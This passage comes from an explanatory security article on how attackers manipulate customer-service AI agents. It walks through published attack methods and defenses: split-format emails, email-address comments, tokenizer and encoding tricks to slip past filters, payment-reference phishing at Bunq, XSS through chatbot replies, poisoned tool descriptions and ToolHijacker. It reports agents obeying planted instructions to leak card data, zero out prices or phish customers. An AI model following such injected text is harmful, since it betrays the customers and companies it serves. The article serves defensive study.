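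An attacker can send an email with an ordinary request for a password reset in the formatted part and a malicious instruction in the plain-text part. Both parts are valid under the email standard. When the employee sees the formatted part and the agent reads the plain text, this undermines the common safeguard of having a person approve actions the agent drafts, because the employee judges the draft against a different message. An attacker can get a similar result with only a formatted part by making the instruction transparent, so that the employee can't see it but the agent still reads it. The attacker's server can also send one picture to the employee's email program and another to the agent.

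The second case relies on the email standard, which allows a comment in parentheses inside an address. Mail servers ignore the comment when they deliver a message. The attacker used their own address but added a comment containing the victim's address, written in the format that web queries use for a separate field. They then passed the identity check as themselves. When the agent looked up the account, it copied the whole address, including the comment, into a web query. The server that received the query found two email addresses and returned the victim's profile.

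As Ayoub and De Ceukelaire point out, neither program was technically wrong. The mail system was supposed to ignore the comment, and the web server was supposed to treat the punctuation in it as the start of a new field. The mistake was to pass the raw address from one to the other.

Comments in email addresses also let an attacker get around a limit on guesses at a verification code. One agent sent the code by email and allowed only a few attempts to enter it. Adding a comment to the address gave the attacker three more attempts, because the counter treated the new spelling as a different address while the mail system treated it as the same one. The extra attempts are of little use if the system generates a new code for each spelling.

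The article doesn't name the affected companies or report how many other agents resisted the same attacks. The cases therefore show that deployed systems have had these flaws, but not how common the flaws are.

### Filters that understand less than the model

Giving every component the same text would prevent the attacks described so far. But an input filter and a language model can still interpret that text differently, because they are different models and the filter is usually much smaller.

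Two models can split the same message differently before either model processes it, because each relies on a tokenizer, a program that divides text into tokens, and tokenizers can divide the same word in different places. In *The TokenBreak Attack* (2025), Evans, Schulz and Yeung of the security company HiddenLayer showed that adding letters to certain words could make a filter miss an attack that the language model behind it still interpreted correctly. Filters were vulnerable if their tokenizers used BPE or WordPiece, two common methods, but not if they used a third, Unigram. A company can check for this weakness before buying a filter by asking which tokenizer it uses.

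Tokenizers can also let a customer forge messages without access to the conversation history. Models that anyone can download use reserved tokens to mark where one speaker's turn ends and another begins. If a customer types something that the tokenizer converts into one of these tokens, the model may treat the text after it as a message from someone else. *Nameless Tokenization* (2026) reports that, without a defense, 27.3% of 16,415 altered spellings of the markers still produced a reserved token. A protective setting reduced this to 5.1%, but the figure was 18.3% on one model. With a redesigned tokenizer, none of the spellings produced a reserved token, and the design guarantees the same result for any spelling.

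The filter may also be unable to read the whole message at once. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, a popular filter, reads at most 512 tokens (a few hundred words) at a time, while the language model it protects may read hundreds of thousands of tokens. The usual solution is to split long messages into pieces, score each piece from 0 to 1 and block the message if any piece scores at least 0.5. If an attacker spreads an instruction over ten pieces and each one scores 0.05, the message passes, even though the language model can put the instruction back together.

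Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Overflow*, measured how often this works by lengthening hostile prompts that each filter had caught when short. When the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 checked the long versions in overlapping pieces, it missed between 27% and 50% of them if the hostile words in each piece stayed together, and more than 99% if harmless text separated the words. Another filter, based on the DeBERTa model, caught every attack padded with a repeated placeholder word but missed up to 92% of those padded with passages from *Pride and Prejudice*.

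These percentages measure only how often the filter missed the prompt. An attack succeeds only if the language model also interprets the scattered instruction correctly and follows it, which Zhou and colleagues tested only on selected examples. The share of attacks that succeed could therefore be much lower. The kitchen shop could also reject chat messages longer than its filter can process at once, since few complaints about a kettle need more than a few hundred words. A length limit would be harder to apply to long email threads and retrieved documents.

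Even a short message can be too difficult for a filter if the attacker puts it in code. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting*, encoded known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, so that a large model could decode them but a small filter could not. They tried 12 harmful requests on each of four public chatbots:

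| Chatbot | Success with the plain jailbreak | Success with the encoded jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Google Gemini | 0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0% | 100% |
| xAI Grok | 92% | 100% |
| Mistral Le Chat | 92% | 92% |

The encoding clearly mattered on Gemini and DeepSeek. On Grok and Le Chat, the plain jailbreak already worked nearly every time, so those results provide little evidence about whether encoding helps an attacker get past a filter. ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI resisted the attack. They often began to write the harmful answer and then removed it, which suggests a second filter was checking their output.

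Fairoze and colleagues also tested 14 filters whose workings they could examine. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, detected the encoded attacks when used as a filter, but took about 3.5 seconds per prompt on average. Purpose-built filters took 5 to 277 milliseconds. A shop that checked every message with DeepSeek-R1 would noticeably delay each reply and probably pay as much for the filter as for the model that answers.

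However, a filter can sometimes flag a suspicious message without decoding it. Tokenizers split ordinary writing into fairly long tokens but break encoded text into many short ones. *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes counting the characters per token, which takes very little computation, and blocking messages with unusually few. An attacker could get around this with a code made of ordinary words. Fairoze and colleagues argue that general chatbots can't ban encoded text because programmers and students have good reasons to use it. A kitchen shop's customers have no such reason, so the shop can be much stricter.

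It would still have to avoid blocking customers who write in other languages, which some tokenizers also split into shorter pieces. Filters already treat languages unequally. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) compared filters' verdicts on the same instructions after rewording and after translation. Rewording in English barely affected most filters. For general-purpose filters, it changed at most 1.4 percentage points more verdicts than a placebo test did. Every filter that changed its verdicts at all did so more often after translation than after rewording. A shop that tests its filter only in English could therefore overestimate how well it works for customers who write in other languages.

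### Can a better filter solve the problem?

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that a fast filter cannot protect every possible language model. Its main theorem is that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a language model and a way of writing hostile prompts for it such that no filter running significantly faster than the model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

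The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a kind of encryption that is quick to create but takes a fixed amount of computing time to open. The attacker locks a harmful instruction inside the puzzle, then hides the puzzle in an innocent-looking prompt by choosing between words that would do equally well. The language model recovers the puzzle from these word choices, spends the time needed to open it and follows the instruction. A filter that has less time can't open the puzzle, so it can't tell the prompt from an ordinary one. The result assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers generally believe but have not proved.

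Several conditions limit how far the theorem applies to a shop. The proof uses a model that Ball and colleagues designed to open such puzzles, and they acknowledge that its behavior is contrived, so the theorem doesn't show that any model on the market has this weakness. It also doesn't apply to a filter that has as much computing time as the model or can inspect the model's internal workings. It requires varied innocent prompts, so it doesn't cover a service where customers choose from a short menu.

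Fairoze and colleagues partly fill the gap between the theorem and real products, since their attack worked on ordinary chatbots. But they do not prove that their codes are hard to decode, and a developer could build a filter that recognizes any particular code, though the attacker could then switch to another. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) extends the theoretical argument to systems that combine fast filters with safety training that makes harmful answers rarer but not impossible.

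Ball and colleagues also proved a similar result for filters that check a model's output. In some situations, even a filter with more computing time than the model can't recognize harmful answers. This applies only where harm is hard to judge, as it may be in a long business plan, and they note that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to judge. The theorem doesn't rule out checking tool calls, because checking whether a refund is larger than the price of the kettle takes one comparison.

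### Repairs that close the gap

The remedy for both the two-part email and the address comment is to convert each message into one standard form before the first check and use only that form afterwards. The kitchen shop could reduce every email to a single plain text without invisible passages, remove comments from email addresses in the same step, and give the result to the filter, the classifier, the language model and the staff. The remedy fails if any later component uses the original email, for example if an employee's screen displays the formatted version.

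To prevent forged histories, Kaya and colleagues recommend storing the conversation on the server, so that the browser sends only the new message. A company that can't do this can have the server sign each genuine message and reject any message without a valid signature. The Eurostar chatbot case is evidence that signatures are useless unless the server enforces them. The signatures also need to cover the order of the messages and the conversation they belong to, or an attacker could rearrange genuine messages or copy them from another chat. Even with a genuine history, the filter should read the earlier messages together with the new one, because a customer can spread an instruction over several turns.

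Neither repair helps when the filter receives the right text but fails to interpret it correctly. The shop also needs to check the action after the language model proposes it. For the kettle, the orchestrator would read the order number and the amount from the tool call, then confirm that order 48213 belongs to the logged-in customer and that $38 is no more than they paid. This check works the same way whether the customer wrote in English, in code or in an invisible part of an email. Even mldangelo, who dismissed most of the Eurostar findings, considers it sound advice to enforce decisions on the server.

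The orchestrator must then send exactly the values it checked. In the address case, the customer's input would have passed a check for a valid email address, and the second address would have appeared only when the agent built the web query. The safe method is to encode the address so that the receiving server treats all its punctuation as part of one value. Looking up the account by the ID from the login session is better still. If an employee has to approve a refund, their screen should show the order number and amount that the payment API will receive, because the email they are reading may differ from the one the model read.

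## How untrusted text reaches the language model and where its reply goes

Even when every component reads the same text, the system can fail if a stranger wrote part of it. The kitchen shop's software copies order records, help articles and old emails into the context, and the language model may follow instructions in any of them. The model's reply then appears in a customer's browser, on an employee's screen or in an inbox, where it can do further harm.

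### Why a language model can't reliably separate instructions from data

Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. They can't protect a language model this way because it reads the whole context as one sequence of tokens, any of which can influence what it writes next.

Role labels are the nearest substitute. Besides the system, assistant and user labels, many models have a "tool" label for text that software has retrieved. AI companies train their models to give this text little or no authority. This training makes a model less likely to follow malicious instructions in an order record, but the model still might. The training also fails if the label is wrong, and Kaya and colleagues point out that changing one token, from "user" to "system", is enough to cause this.

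Even with perfect labels, the model would find it hard to judge which instructions to follow. The shop wants it to act when a customer writes "send it to my work address instead", but a delivery note asking the courier to ring the neighbor is an instruction for someone else. Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Agent Backbones*, argue that models are useful because they follow instructions in ordinary language, so these weaknesses are "insecure features rather than bugs to be patched". Training can improve the model's judgment, but a model that ignored all instructions from customers would be useless to the shop.

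Bazinska and colleagues also treat each call to a model as independent, meaning that the model retains nothing between calls and receives the full context each time. If the shop's software retrieves a hostile note early in a conversation and keeps it in the context, the model processes the note again before every later reply. It may follow the note on the fifth call even if it didn't on the first four.

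### Where outsiders can write

A support system reads many fields that outsiders can fill in:

| Text | Who can write it | When the model may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Gift message or delivery note | The buyer or the courier | Someone asks about the order |
| Payment reference | Anyone who sends the customer money | The customer asks about recent payments |
| Ticket or email thread | Anyone who knows the support address | The system drafts a reply or an employee asks for a summary |
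| Review, forum comment or profile page | Usually anyone with an account | A customer asks about a product or policy |
| Invoice or other uploaded document | Whoever produced the document | A customer asks the system to process it |

*How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) also lists merchant details and notes in customer records as sources of untrusted text. Many of these fields are older than the AI system that reads them. Their designers had to make sure that a payment reference fitted on a bank statement, but had no reason to consider that software might treat it as an instruction.

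### A two-cent transfer at Bunq

Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers, has an AI assistant in its app that answers customers' questions about their accounts. Vissers and Van hamme's security company, Blue41, tested the assistant and found that a stranger could control its reply to a customer by sending that customer money.

The attacker transferred €0.02 to the target and wrote an instruction in the description field. The instruction had no effect until the target opened the app and made a routine request to the assistant, such as to see recent transactions. The assistant then fetched the transaction records, including the €0.02 transfer, and put them in the model's context. The model followed the instruction and wrote a message asking the target to confirm their identity again, as if the request came from the bank.

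This phishing message had advantages over a phishing email. It appeared inside the bank's own app and could mention the customer's real transactions. The attacker needed neither malware nor access to the customer's phone, and the customer had done nothing careless before the message appeared.

Bunq already had filters against prompt injection. In Blue41's tests, a filter flagged a crude attack with high confidence, but a carefully worded description was hard to tell apart from ordinary transaction data. A more accurate filter that still checked one field at a time would not necessarily have helped, because the description became dangerous only in combination with the customer's question and the other records.

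The attack was a controlled demonstration, so it shows that the flaw existed but not how often an attempt would have succeeded. Blue41 confirmed that the bank's changes fixed the flaw. Blue41 and Bunq had discussed several remedies, including restricting links in replies, monitoring the assistant for unusual output and giving the model fewer fields. For example, the model needs only amounts and dates to answer a customer who asks how much they spent in March, so the software can leave out the payment descriptions, but it can't do this when a customer asks what a payment was for.

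### Forged policies and forged approvals

Outsiders can also write text that a support system treats as the company's own. Many systems use a crawler, a program that regularly copies pages from the company's website into the collection that retrieval searches. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe a crawler that treated official policy pages and community forum comments alike. An attacker posted a comment mentioning a nonexistent promo code. Once the crawler had copied the comment, an agent answering a question about discounts could find it and cite it as a source. The citation looked the same on the employee's screen as one to any internal document.

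The forum comment needed only a false statement, not an instruction, so a filter that looks for commands would not have caught it. Someone could do the same to the kitchen shop by posting that it accepts returns for two years. The model would be working as designed when it repeated the claim to a customer.

An attacker can also use a username to place text among the official pages. Crawlers fetch certain standard addresses, such as a site's "sitemap" page, and Ayoub and De Ceukelaire found that many platforms let users register some of these words as usernames. A user who registers "sitemap" controls the page at that address. In the researchers' example, the crawler indexed the user's profile text as trusted company content on every visit, including instructions for the model to follow when a customer typed a particular phrase.

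An attacker can forge earlier messages in an email thread. Email programs put a ">" in front of each line quoted from an earlier message, and some support software uses these marks to display a thread as separate messages from different people. In one attack, the attacker typed a fake quoted reply from the support team into an email. The software displayed the quote as a message from an employee, and the AI agent took it as internal approval for a $4,200 refund. Anyone who can send an email can attempt this, whereas forging the history of a plugin chatbot requires tampering with web requests. The company can prevent it by rebuilding the thread from its own record of sent messages and treating everything in an incoming email, including quotes, as the sender's words.

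An attacker may not need to know which threads exist. Some support systems give each ticket its own email address with a predictable number. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe another attack in which the attacker blind-copies one email to 100 such addresses, and the email is added to every ticket whose address matches. The email contains instructions for the agent to summarize the ticket and include the summary in a web address on the attacker's server. When the agent opens that address, the attacker receives the summary.

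Tool results can contain forged text too. One agent inserted the customer's offer number into a file path without checking it. An attacker uploaded a data file in place of a profile picture, then supplied an "offer number" that pointed to the file. The agent fetched the attacker's file instead of the real offer and read a discount code from it.

### Customer reviews in chatbot plugins

Unlike Ayoub and De Ceukelaire's cases, the study by Kaya and colleagues shows how common such exposure is in one part of the market. The 17 chatbot plugins they studied were on 10,417 websites in August 2024 and 17,474 by April 2025. Eight of the plugins let visitors forge the conversation history, and 15 could copy text from the owner's website without separating the owner's words from those of visitors.

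To see whether this happened in practice, Kaya and colleagues randomly selected 100 online shops that used the most popular plugin. Of these, 36 displayed customer reviews or comments on their product pages. The researchers asked each of these shops' chatbots about complaints in existing reviews, and 13 answered with specific details, which meant that the reviews had reached the model. The true number is probably higher, because they asked each chatbot at most five questions and several refused to discuss other customers. The study did not cover larger platforms such as Zendesk, which the researchers expected to have fewer of these problems.

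Most of the plugins also gave the copied text too much authority. Of the 15 that copied it, seven passed it to the model under the system label, four under the assistant label, three under the user label and only one under the tool label.

Kaya and colleagues tested the effect of the label in a simulated shop that sold water bottles. A hostile review contained instructions for the chatbot to search the web for a competing brand and show the customer the resulting links. Each of 11 models answered an honest customer's question about the product ten times. The attack succeeded in about 40% of runs when the software added the review to the end of the system prompt, and in 13% when the review arrived under the tool label.

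The difference was largest for some of the more capable models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 followed the review in nine of ten runs when the review was in the system prompt, but in only one when it had the tool label. OpenAI's o4-mini followed it in all ten runs in the system prompt and in none with the tool label. The older and smaller GPT-4o mini never followed it in either position. Kaya and colleagues think the stronger models were more vulnerable to text in the system prompt because they follow instructions there more closely. A shop with a badly built plugin could therefore become less secure by upgrading its model.

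Website owners can also write a stricter system prompt. Kaya and colleagues compared three prompts based on those they had found on real websites. The permissive one told the chatbot to act as a sales agent, the second forbade tasks outside that role, and the third also banned programming specifically. The attacker tried either to get free programming work from the chatbot or to make it post a malicious link with its notification tool. The table shows average success rates across the 11 models:

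| Attack | Permissive prompt | Limits on role | Limits on role and programming ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, requested in a customer message | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Programming, requested in a forged assistant message | 59% | 38% | 15% |
| Malicious link, requested in a customer message | 37% | 38% | 37% |
| Malicious link, requested in a forged assistant message | 48% | 67% | 71% |

The stricter prompts stopped the chatbot from doing programming work when customers asked for it, but did not reduce misuse of the tool. This is probably because posting notifications was part of the chatbot's role, so a ban on tasks outside that role did not cover notifications with the wrong content. Adding rules to the tool's own instructions reduced the success of the attacks by 40% to 75%, but many still worked.

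To help site owners leave out reviews, Kaya and colleagues built a program that uses a language model to find the parts of a web page that visitors wrote. On three pages from each of ten shops, it found the right sections and wrongly flagged only one other, costing about $0.05 per page. Owners need such help because only two of the 15 plugins recorded in their dashboards which text the chatbot had retrieved. Kaya and colleagues told the makers of the two most popular plugins about the risk from visitors' text, but neither had acted when the study came out.

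### When a reply runs as code

A chat window is usually part of a web page, which is written in HTML and can include scripts for the browser to run. If the window inserts the model's reply into the page as HTML, the browser may run a script contained in the reply, a problem called cross-site scripting (XSS). The script runs in the user's logged-in session and can often do whatever the user could do on the site.

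Eurostar's chatbot had this flaw, but its testers could run a script only in their own browser. The flaw is much more serious if an outsider can put the script into someone else's conversation. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes how the firm did this with the chatbot of its own, unnamed business bank.

The bank's chatbot could look up transactions and add payees. A tester asked it to add a payee whose name was a piece of HTML, and the browser treated the name in the reply as part of the page. A filter blocked one well-known way to start a script, but a less common one worked within two minutes of the tester's first use of the chatbot. The page also had no rule limiting which servers it could load scripts from. Positive Security's script retrieved only the tester's own email address, but it could have sent the bank other requests as the tester. The remaining obstacle to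 emptying the account was the bank's extra confirmation for sensitive actions.

The attack so far required the victim to paste it into the chat, so Positive Security hid it in a PDF invoice as white text on a white background. The script ran when a customer uploaded the invoice and asked the chatbot to add the payee. The hidden text also asked the chatbot to repeat the payee's strange name in full so that the customer could verify it. This polite request was less likely to trigger the bank's filters than a direct order to the AI.

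Positive Security then tried bank transfers. References on SEPA transfers, the standard euro payments between European banks, can have at most 140 characters and can't contain the angle brackets that HTML needs. On an ordinary website, these limits make it very hard to deliver a script through a reference. The firm got around them by writing the forbidden characters as abbreviations, splitting the attack between two one-cent transfers and having the model put it back together.

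The evidence for the transfer attack is weaker than for the invoice attack. In the recorded demonstration, the tester's own question repeated some of the instructions, because the firm did not want to send many hostile transfers through a live banking system. It is therefore unproven whether a customer's ordinary question would have been enough. The bank first classified the flaw as one that users could exploit only against themselves. It fixed the problem two days after the first report.

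A script can also attack the company's staff. In 2025 researchers at the news site Cybernews tested Lena, Lenovo's customer-service chatbot. According to ITPro's *Flaw in Lenovo’s customer service AI chatbot*, they sent a single 400-character message that began with an ordinary question about a laptop and then asked for the answer in several formats, including HTML. The reply contained code that made the browser send its session cookies to the researchers' server. A session cookie shows a website that the user has already logged in, so someone who steals it can often impersonate that user.

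The same conversation could then reach an employee. The researchers said they also got the human agent's session cookies once Lena transferred the chat, according to a statement quoted in BetaNews' *Lenovo's Lena AI chatbot had weakness that let attackers hijack sessions*. The transfer, normally a safety measure, delivered the attack to someone with more access than the customer. Cybernews' *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025) lists data theft and access to other parts of the company's network as possible consequences. Lenovo has since taken steps to protect its systems, according to Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Too-Trusting Lenovo Chatbot Could Have Let Hackers In* (2025). The bank in Positive Security's test also forwarded one test conversation to a human agent, but the firm did not test whether the script would run there.

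A chatbot's output can also leave the system by email. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-11952* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a medium-severity flaw in the Oct8ne chatbot that let an attacker run a script in a victim's browser through an emailed transcript. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe an attack that needed no script, on a chatbot that accepted messages by email without properly checking who had sent them. By forging the victim's address, the attacker got the chatbot to send the victim a phishing message from the company's real support address.

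Software can prevent script injection more reliably than prompt injection. Before displaying a reply, it can replace the characters that start an HTML tag with codes that the browser shows as ordinary text. Positive Security's bank appears to have done this. The kitchen shop would need the same protection in the customer's chat window, the employees' console and emailed transcripts, because the script could run in any of them. A rule that lets the page load scripts only from the shop's own servers would add a second defense.

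Links and images need their own limits. If the chat window loads images automatically, a hostile instruction can make the model include an image whose web address contains the customer's data, and the browser sends that data to the attacker's server when it requests the image. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let attackers extract data through indirect prompt injection without any action by the user (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). But rules about code and images can't stop a false request in plain words, like the one in Bunq's app.

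### How well current models resist

AI companies publish their own test results for new models in documents called system cards. In OpenAI's tests, direct prompt injection now rarely works on its models, while indirect injection works more often. According to Cross, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its GPT-6 Sol model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. This means that about one in 10,000 direct attacks and about one in 35 indirect attacks succeeded.

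The previous generation had a similar gap. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that about one in 2,000 direct attacks from GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attack system, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks that arrived through tools and outside content succeeded more often. The results for these indirect attacks are more relevant to the kitchen shop because customer-service systems read a lot of such content.

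In September 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an external benchmark for indirect prompt injection. This shows progress, but a shop also needs to know how often attacks still succeed and how many attempts the attacker had. Anthropic's card for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, gave both figures in February 2026, according to VentureBeat. In a restricted programming environment, the attack failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, using extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the success rate reached 78.6% without Anthropic's additional safeguards and 57.1% with them.

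Google's Gemini models were the least resistant in Kaya and colleagues' tests of older models.

Bazinska and colleagues compared 34 models using attacks from an online game. Participants wrote 194,331 different attacks against ten simulated applications, each with three levels of protection. Models were more secure when they reasoned before answering, but larger models were not generally more secure than smaller ones. A shop could therefore choose a smaller, less expensive model without necessarily giving up security, though reasoning takes time and makes each reply more expensive.

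A public chat window lets attackers see how the model responded to a failed attempt, change the wording and try again in a new conversation. Even if an attacker learned nothing between attempts, a one-in-35 chance of success per attempt would give about even odds of at least one success in 24 independent tries. The shop can limit how many messages an account sends, but an attacker may be able to open more accounts or use a chat that requires no login.

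Limits on messages do even less against text placed in a review or help page, because honest customers trigger the attack when they ask questions. Suppose 1,000 customers ask the kitchen shop about a kettle, and each time the model reads the same hostile review. If the model followed the review in 2.87% of conversations, the attack would reach about 29 customers, although the attacker had posted only once. The actual number could be far lower or higher, since a particular review may work almost never or nearly every time. The rate also depends on how the shop builds its system. A model that ignores the review's instructions under the tool label may follow them in the system prompt, as Claude Sonnet 4 did.

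## How the language model chooses and fills in tool calls

The kitchen shop's model can propose tool calls as well as write replies, so a hostile review could trigger a call that changes an order or sends a customer's data to a stranger. If the model could only write replies, the review could do harm only through their text.

An attacker can interfere at every step of a tool call:

| Step | What an attacker can influence | Check that is often missing |
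|---|---|---|
| The model reads the tool descriptions | The description of any tool from an outside supplier | Does the text match the version the company approved? |
| The model picks a tool | The choice, through any text in the context | Does this request need this tool? |
| The model fills in the arguments | Any value copied from a message or record | Is the value in the right format, and does it belong to this customer? |
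| The orchestrator executes the call | How many calls run, and in what order | Is there a limit, or a person who must approve? |
| The result returns to the context | Free text in the record, or which record comes back | Did the data come from the expected place? |

Tamir Ishay Sharbat, a researcher at the security company Zenity, described this gap at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025. He said companies often filter what goes into an agent (a language model with tools) and what comes out, but "there's no filter between the LLM and its tools" (SC Media, *Black Hat*, 2025).

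### How descriptions steer the choice of tool

The model has no access to a tool's code, so it normally chooses by the tool's name, plain-language description and list of arguments. *ToolTweak* (2025) identifies these as the most common information for this purpose. Whoever writes the description therefore influences when the model uses the tool.

The kitchen shop wrote its own three tool descriptions, so this risk is small. The risk grows when a company connects tools from other suppliers, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard from late 2024 for linking models to tools. In an attack called tool poisoning, the supplier hides instructions for the model in a tool's description. The model receives all the descriptions before any tool runs, so a poisoned tool can do harm even if the model never calls it. For example, the description of a parcel-tracking tool could include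 an instruction to refund the whole order whenever a customer complains about one item.

*MCPTox* (2025) tests this attack with 1,348 malicious cases based on 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers, the programs that offer the tools. According to *Weighing the Envelope* (2026), the 20 agent setups generally failed its tests, and more capable models were often easier to exploit. Kaya and colleagues saw a similar pattern when hostile reviews ended up in the system prompt.

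*MCPTox* found that ordinary indirect prompt injections worked much less often when they were moved into tool descriptions. The successful attacks instead presented the malicious command as a required step in using the tool. A company that has tested its model only with hostile emails and web pages therefore knows little about how the model handles hostile tool descriptions.

A tool description that contains no commands can also lead an agent to choose the tool. *MCPXKIT* (2025) tested a tool described simply as the best option, and the attack worked more than 70% of the time. The study ran each attack only ten times, so the figure is rough.

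Large companies may have too many tools to describe in one context. Their software first retrieves a shortlist, and the model then chooses from it. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, write the retrieval step as:

$$D_k = \text{Top-}k_{\,d_j \in D}\;\mathrm{Sim}\big(f_q(q),\, f_d(d_j)\big)$$

Here *q* is the request, *D* is the whole tool library and *dⱼ* is the document describing one tool. The functions *f* turn text into lists of numbers, and Sim measures how alike two lists are. The *k* tools most similar to the request form the shortlist *Dₖ*.

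Shi and colleagues' attack, ToolHijacker, plants one malicious tool in the library and writes its description in two halves. The first half resembles the requests that the attacker wants to capture, so that the tool makes the shortlist. The second half persuades the model to choose it. In a test on one type of request with OpenAI's GPT-4o, the attack needed both:

| Description contains | Tool makes the shortlist | Model chooses the tool |
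|---|---|---|
| Both halves | 100% | 99% |
| Only the half written for retrieval | 100% | 5% |
| Only the half written for the model | 65% | 63% |

The attackers wrote the malicious tool's description without seeing the target system, testing it on their own imitation with a different language model and five sample requests. Across seven types of request, GPT-4o chose the malicious tool 96% of the time from a library of about 200 tools, and 85% of the time from one of 9,650. A description that was simply an instruction to pick the tool worked only 4% of the time in the smaller library, mostly because the tool rarely made the shortlist.

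The defenses that Shi and colleagues tested did little to stop ToolHijacker. The attack still succeeded in more than 99% of trials against StruQ, which trains a model to keep instructions apart from data. A filter for improbable text missed 86% of the malicious tool descriptions written by a language model, because they read like normal ones. These experiments used models from 2024 and earlier, so current success rates may be quite different. The attacker also has to get a tool into the library, and the harm depends on what that tool does once the model calls it.

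A company can review each tool's description before connecting the tool, but *MCPThreatHive* (2026) points out that MCP doesn't tie a description to a fixed version, so a supplier can change the text after approval. Descriptions can also contain invisible characters that the model reads but a reviewer misses. The company can remove these characters, store the approved text and refuse any tool whose description no longer matches it. *Weighing the Envelope* mentions generating the description from the tool's code instead. This is impractical when the tool runs on a supplier's server and the company can't see the code.

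### Arguments copied from the conversation

The model fills in arguments mostly by copying values, as it did when it took the kettle's order number from the customer's message. A copied value can pass the orchestrator's type check and still be wrong.

A tool call can expose private data even when its arguments are valid. For *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), researchers at the security company Tenable built a travel-booking agent on Copilot Studio and loaded it with invented customers and credit card numbers. They gave it the tool that fetches one reservation by its number, instead of the one that fetches a list, so that each customer would see only their own booking. Then they asked for reservations 23 to 25. The model called the tool once for each number and returned the card details for all three. The system didn't check whether the reservations belonged to the person asking,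 which is a matter of whose permissions the call uses.

The agent also had a tool for editing reservations, meant for customer changes such as new dates or an extra guest. The tool could write to every field in the record, including the price. A prompt injection got the model to change the price from $1,000 to $0.

Tenable had given the agent restrictive instructions, but instructions work only if the model follows them. Tenable recommends limiting updates to specific fields or values, a restriction that holds even when the model ignores its instructions. For example, the travel company could replace its general editing tool with one that accepts only a reservation number and new dates. The model could not use that tool to change a price, however a request was worded.

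Some arguments are dangerous because the receiving system interprets them. For example, one company's software treated an "offer number" as a file path to an attacker's upload. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire confirmed that flaw by adding characters that mean "go up one folder" to a real offer number.

The model had little chance of detecting the forged file, because it had called the right tool, the tool had run without an error, and the result arrived in the usual format. Labeling the result as tool output wouldn't have helped much, since the file could mislead the model with a false fact and no instruction. The company could have prevented the attack with ordinary software checks. The orchestrator could have accepted only arguments with the exact format of an offer number, and the tool could have looked offers up in a database that customers can't write to. The upload page could also have rejected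 files that aren't images.

Text from one tool can change the arguments that the model sends to another. *Confused ChatGPT* (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026) examines the apps that outside developers offer inside ChatGPT, which numbered 888 by May 2026. All the apps in a conversation share one context. In one test, a malicious app added an instruction to replace Tokyo with Osaka in hotel searches. When the user then asked an honest app for a hotel in Tokyo, the model sent that app the wrong city. In a second version, the planted text made the model call the honest app's tools without any request from the user. The researchers demonstrated both versions on six models, the newest being GPT-5.5.

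Two undocumented settings made the attack stronger by letting an app give its message the authority of a system message and hide it from the user. The researchers had reported the settings, but OpenAI had not closed them when the study came out. Closing them would not change the shared context, which doesn't record who wrote what.

A customer-service agent that combines tools from a payment company, a courier and a review site has a similar weakness. Showing the customer the arguments before an important call runs helps catch wrong values. A traveler who sees "Osaka" will probably object, but a customer can't check an internal account number they have never seen.

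### Three abilities that together allow data theft

To steal data through indirect prompt injection, an attacker needs an agent that can do three things:

- read private data
- read text that outsiders wrote
- send something to a place the attacker can see.

The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Suppose a stranger emails the kitchen shop's AI support agent with instructions to send them other customers' order histories. If the agent can't read order records, it has nothing private to send. If it never reads email from strangers, the instructions don't reach it. If it can't send anything outside the shop, it may still look up the orders, but the stranger never receives them.

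Willison prefers these limits to better filters because each one works even if the model obeys the attacker every time. He argues that stopping 99% of attacks is not good enough, because an attacker will find the remaining 1%. He considers the ability to send data out the easiest of the three capabilities to remove.

This is hard in customer service because the agent has to read strangers' messages and reply to them. In Tenable's test, the attacker was the customer, so the agent's reply delivered the stolen card numbers. In such a case, the company's remaining option is to limit the tools to that customer's records during a conversation. When a third party plants the instructions, the reply goes to an honest customer, and the company can stop the theft by blocking the other ways the agent can send data out.

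Some tools that appear only to retrieve data also send it out. A tool that reads web pages, for example, sends the server the address of each page it requests. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire used this to steal login codes from a support inbox. They sent the agent an email that appeared to come from the social network X, asking it to open a web address containing the code from the next message. Then they requested a password reset for the company's own X account. X sent a genuine code to the inbox, and the agent put the code into an address on the attackers' server and tried to open that address. The attack worked only because the agent had retained the earlier email when the code arrived.

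Removing one of the three abilities prevents data theft, but other harms may still be possible. For example, the $0 trip required neither access to private data nor a way to send anything out.

### The Copilot Studio demonstration

In October 2024 Microsoft published a video about a customer-service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built on Copilot Studio. Without needing an employee to take part, the agent monitored an email inbox for client requests, looked up each client's previous projects and forwarded the request to a suitable consultant.

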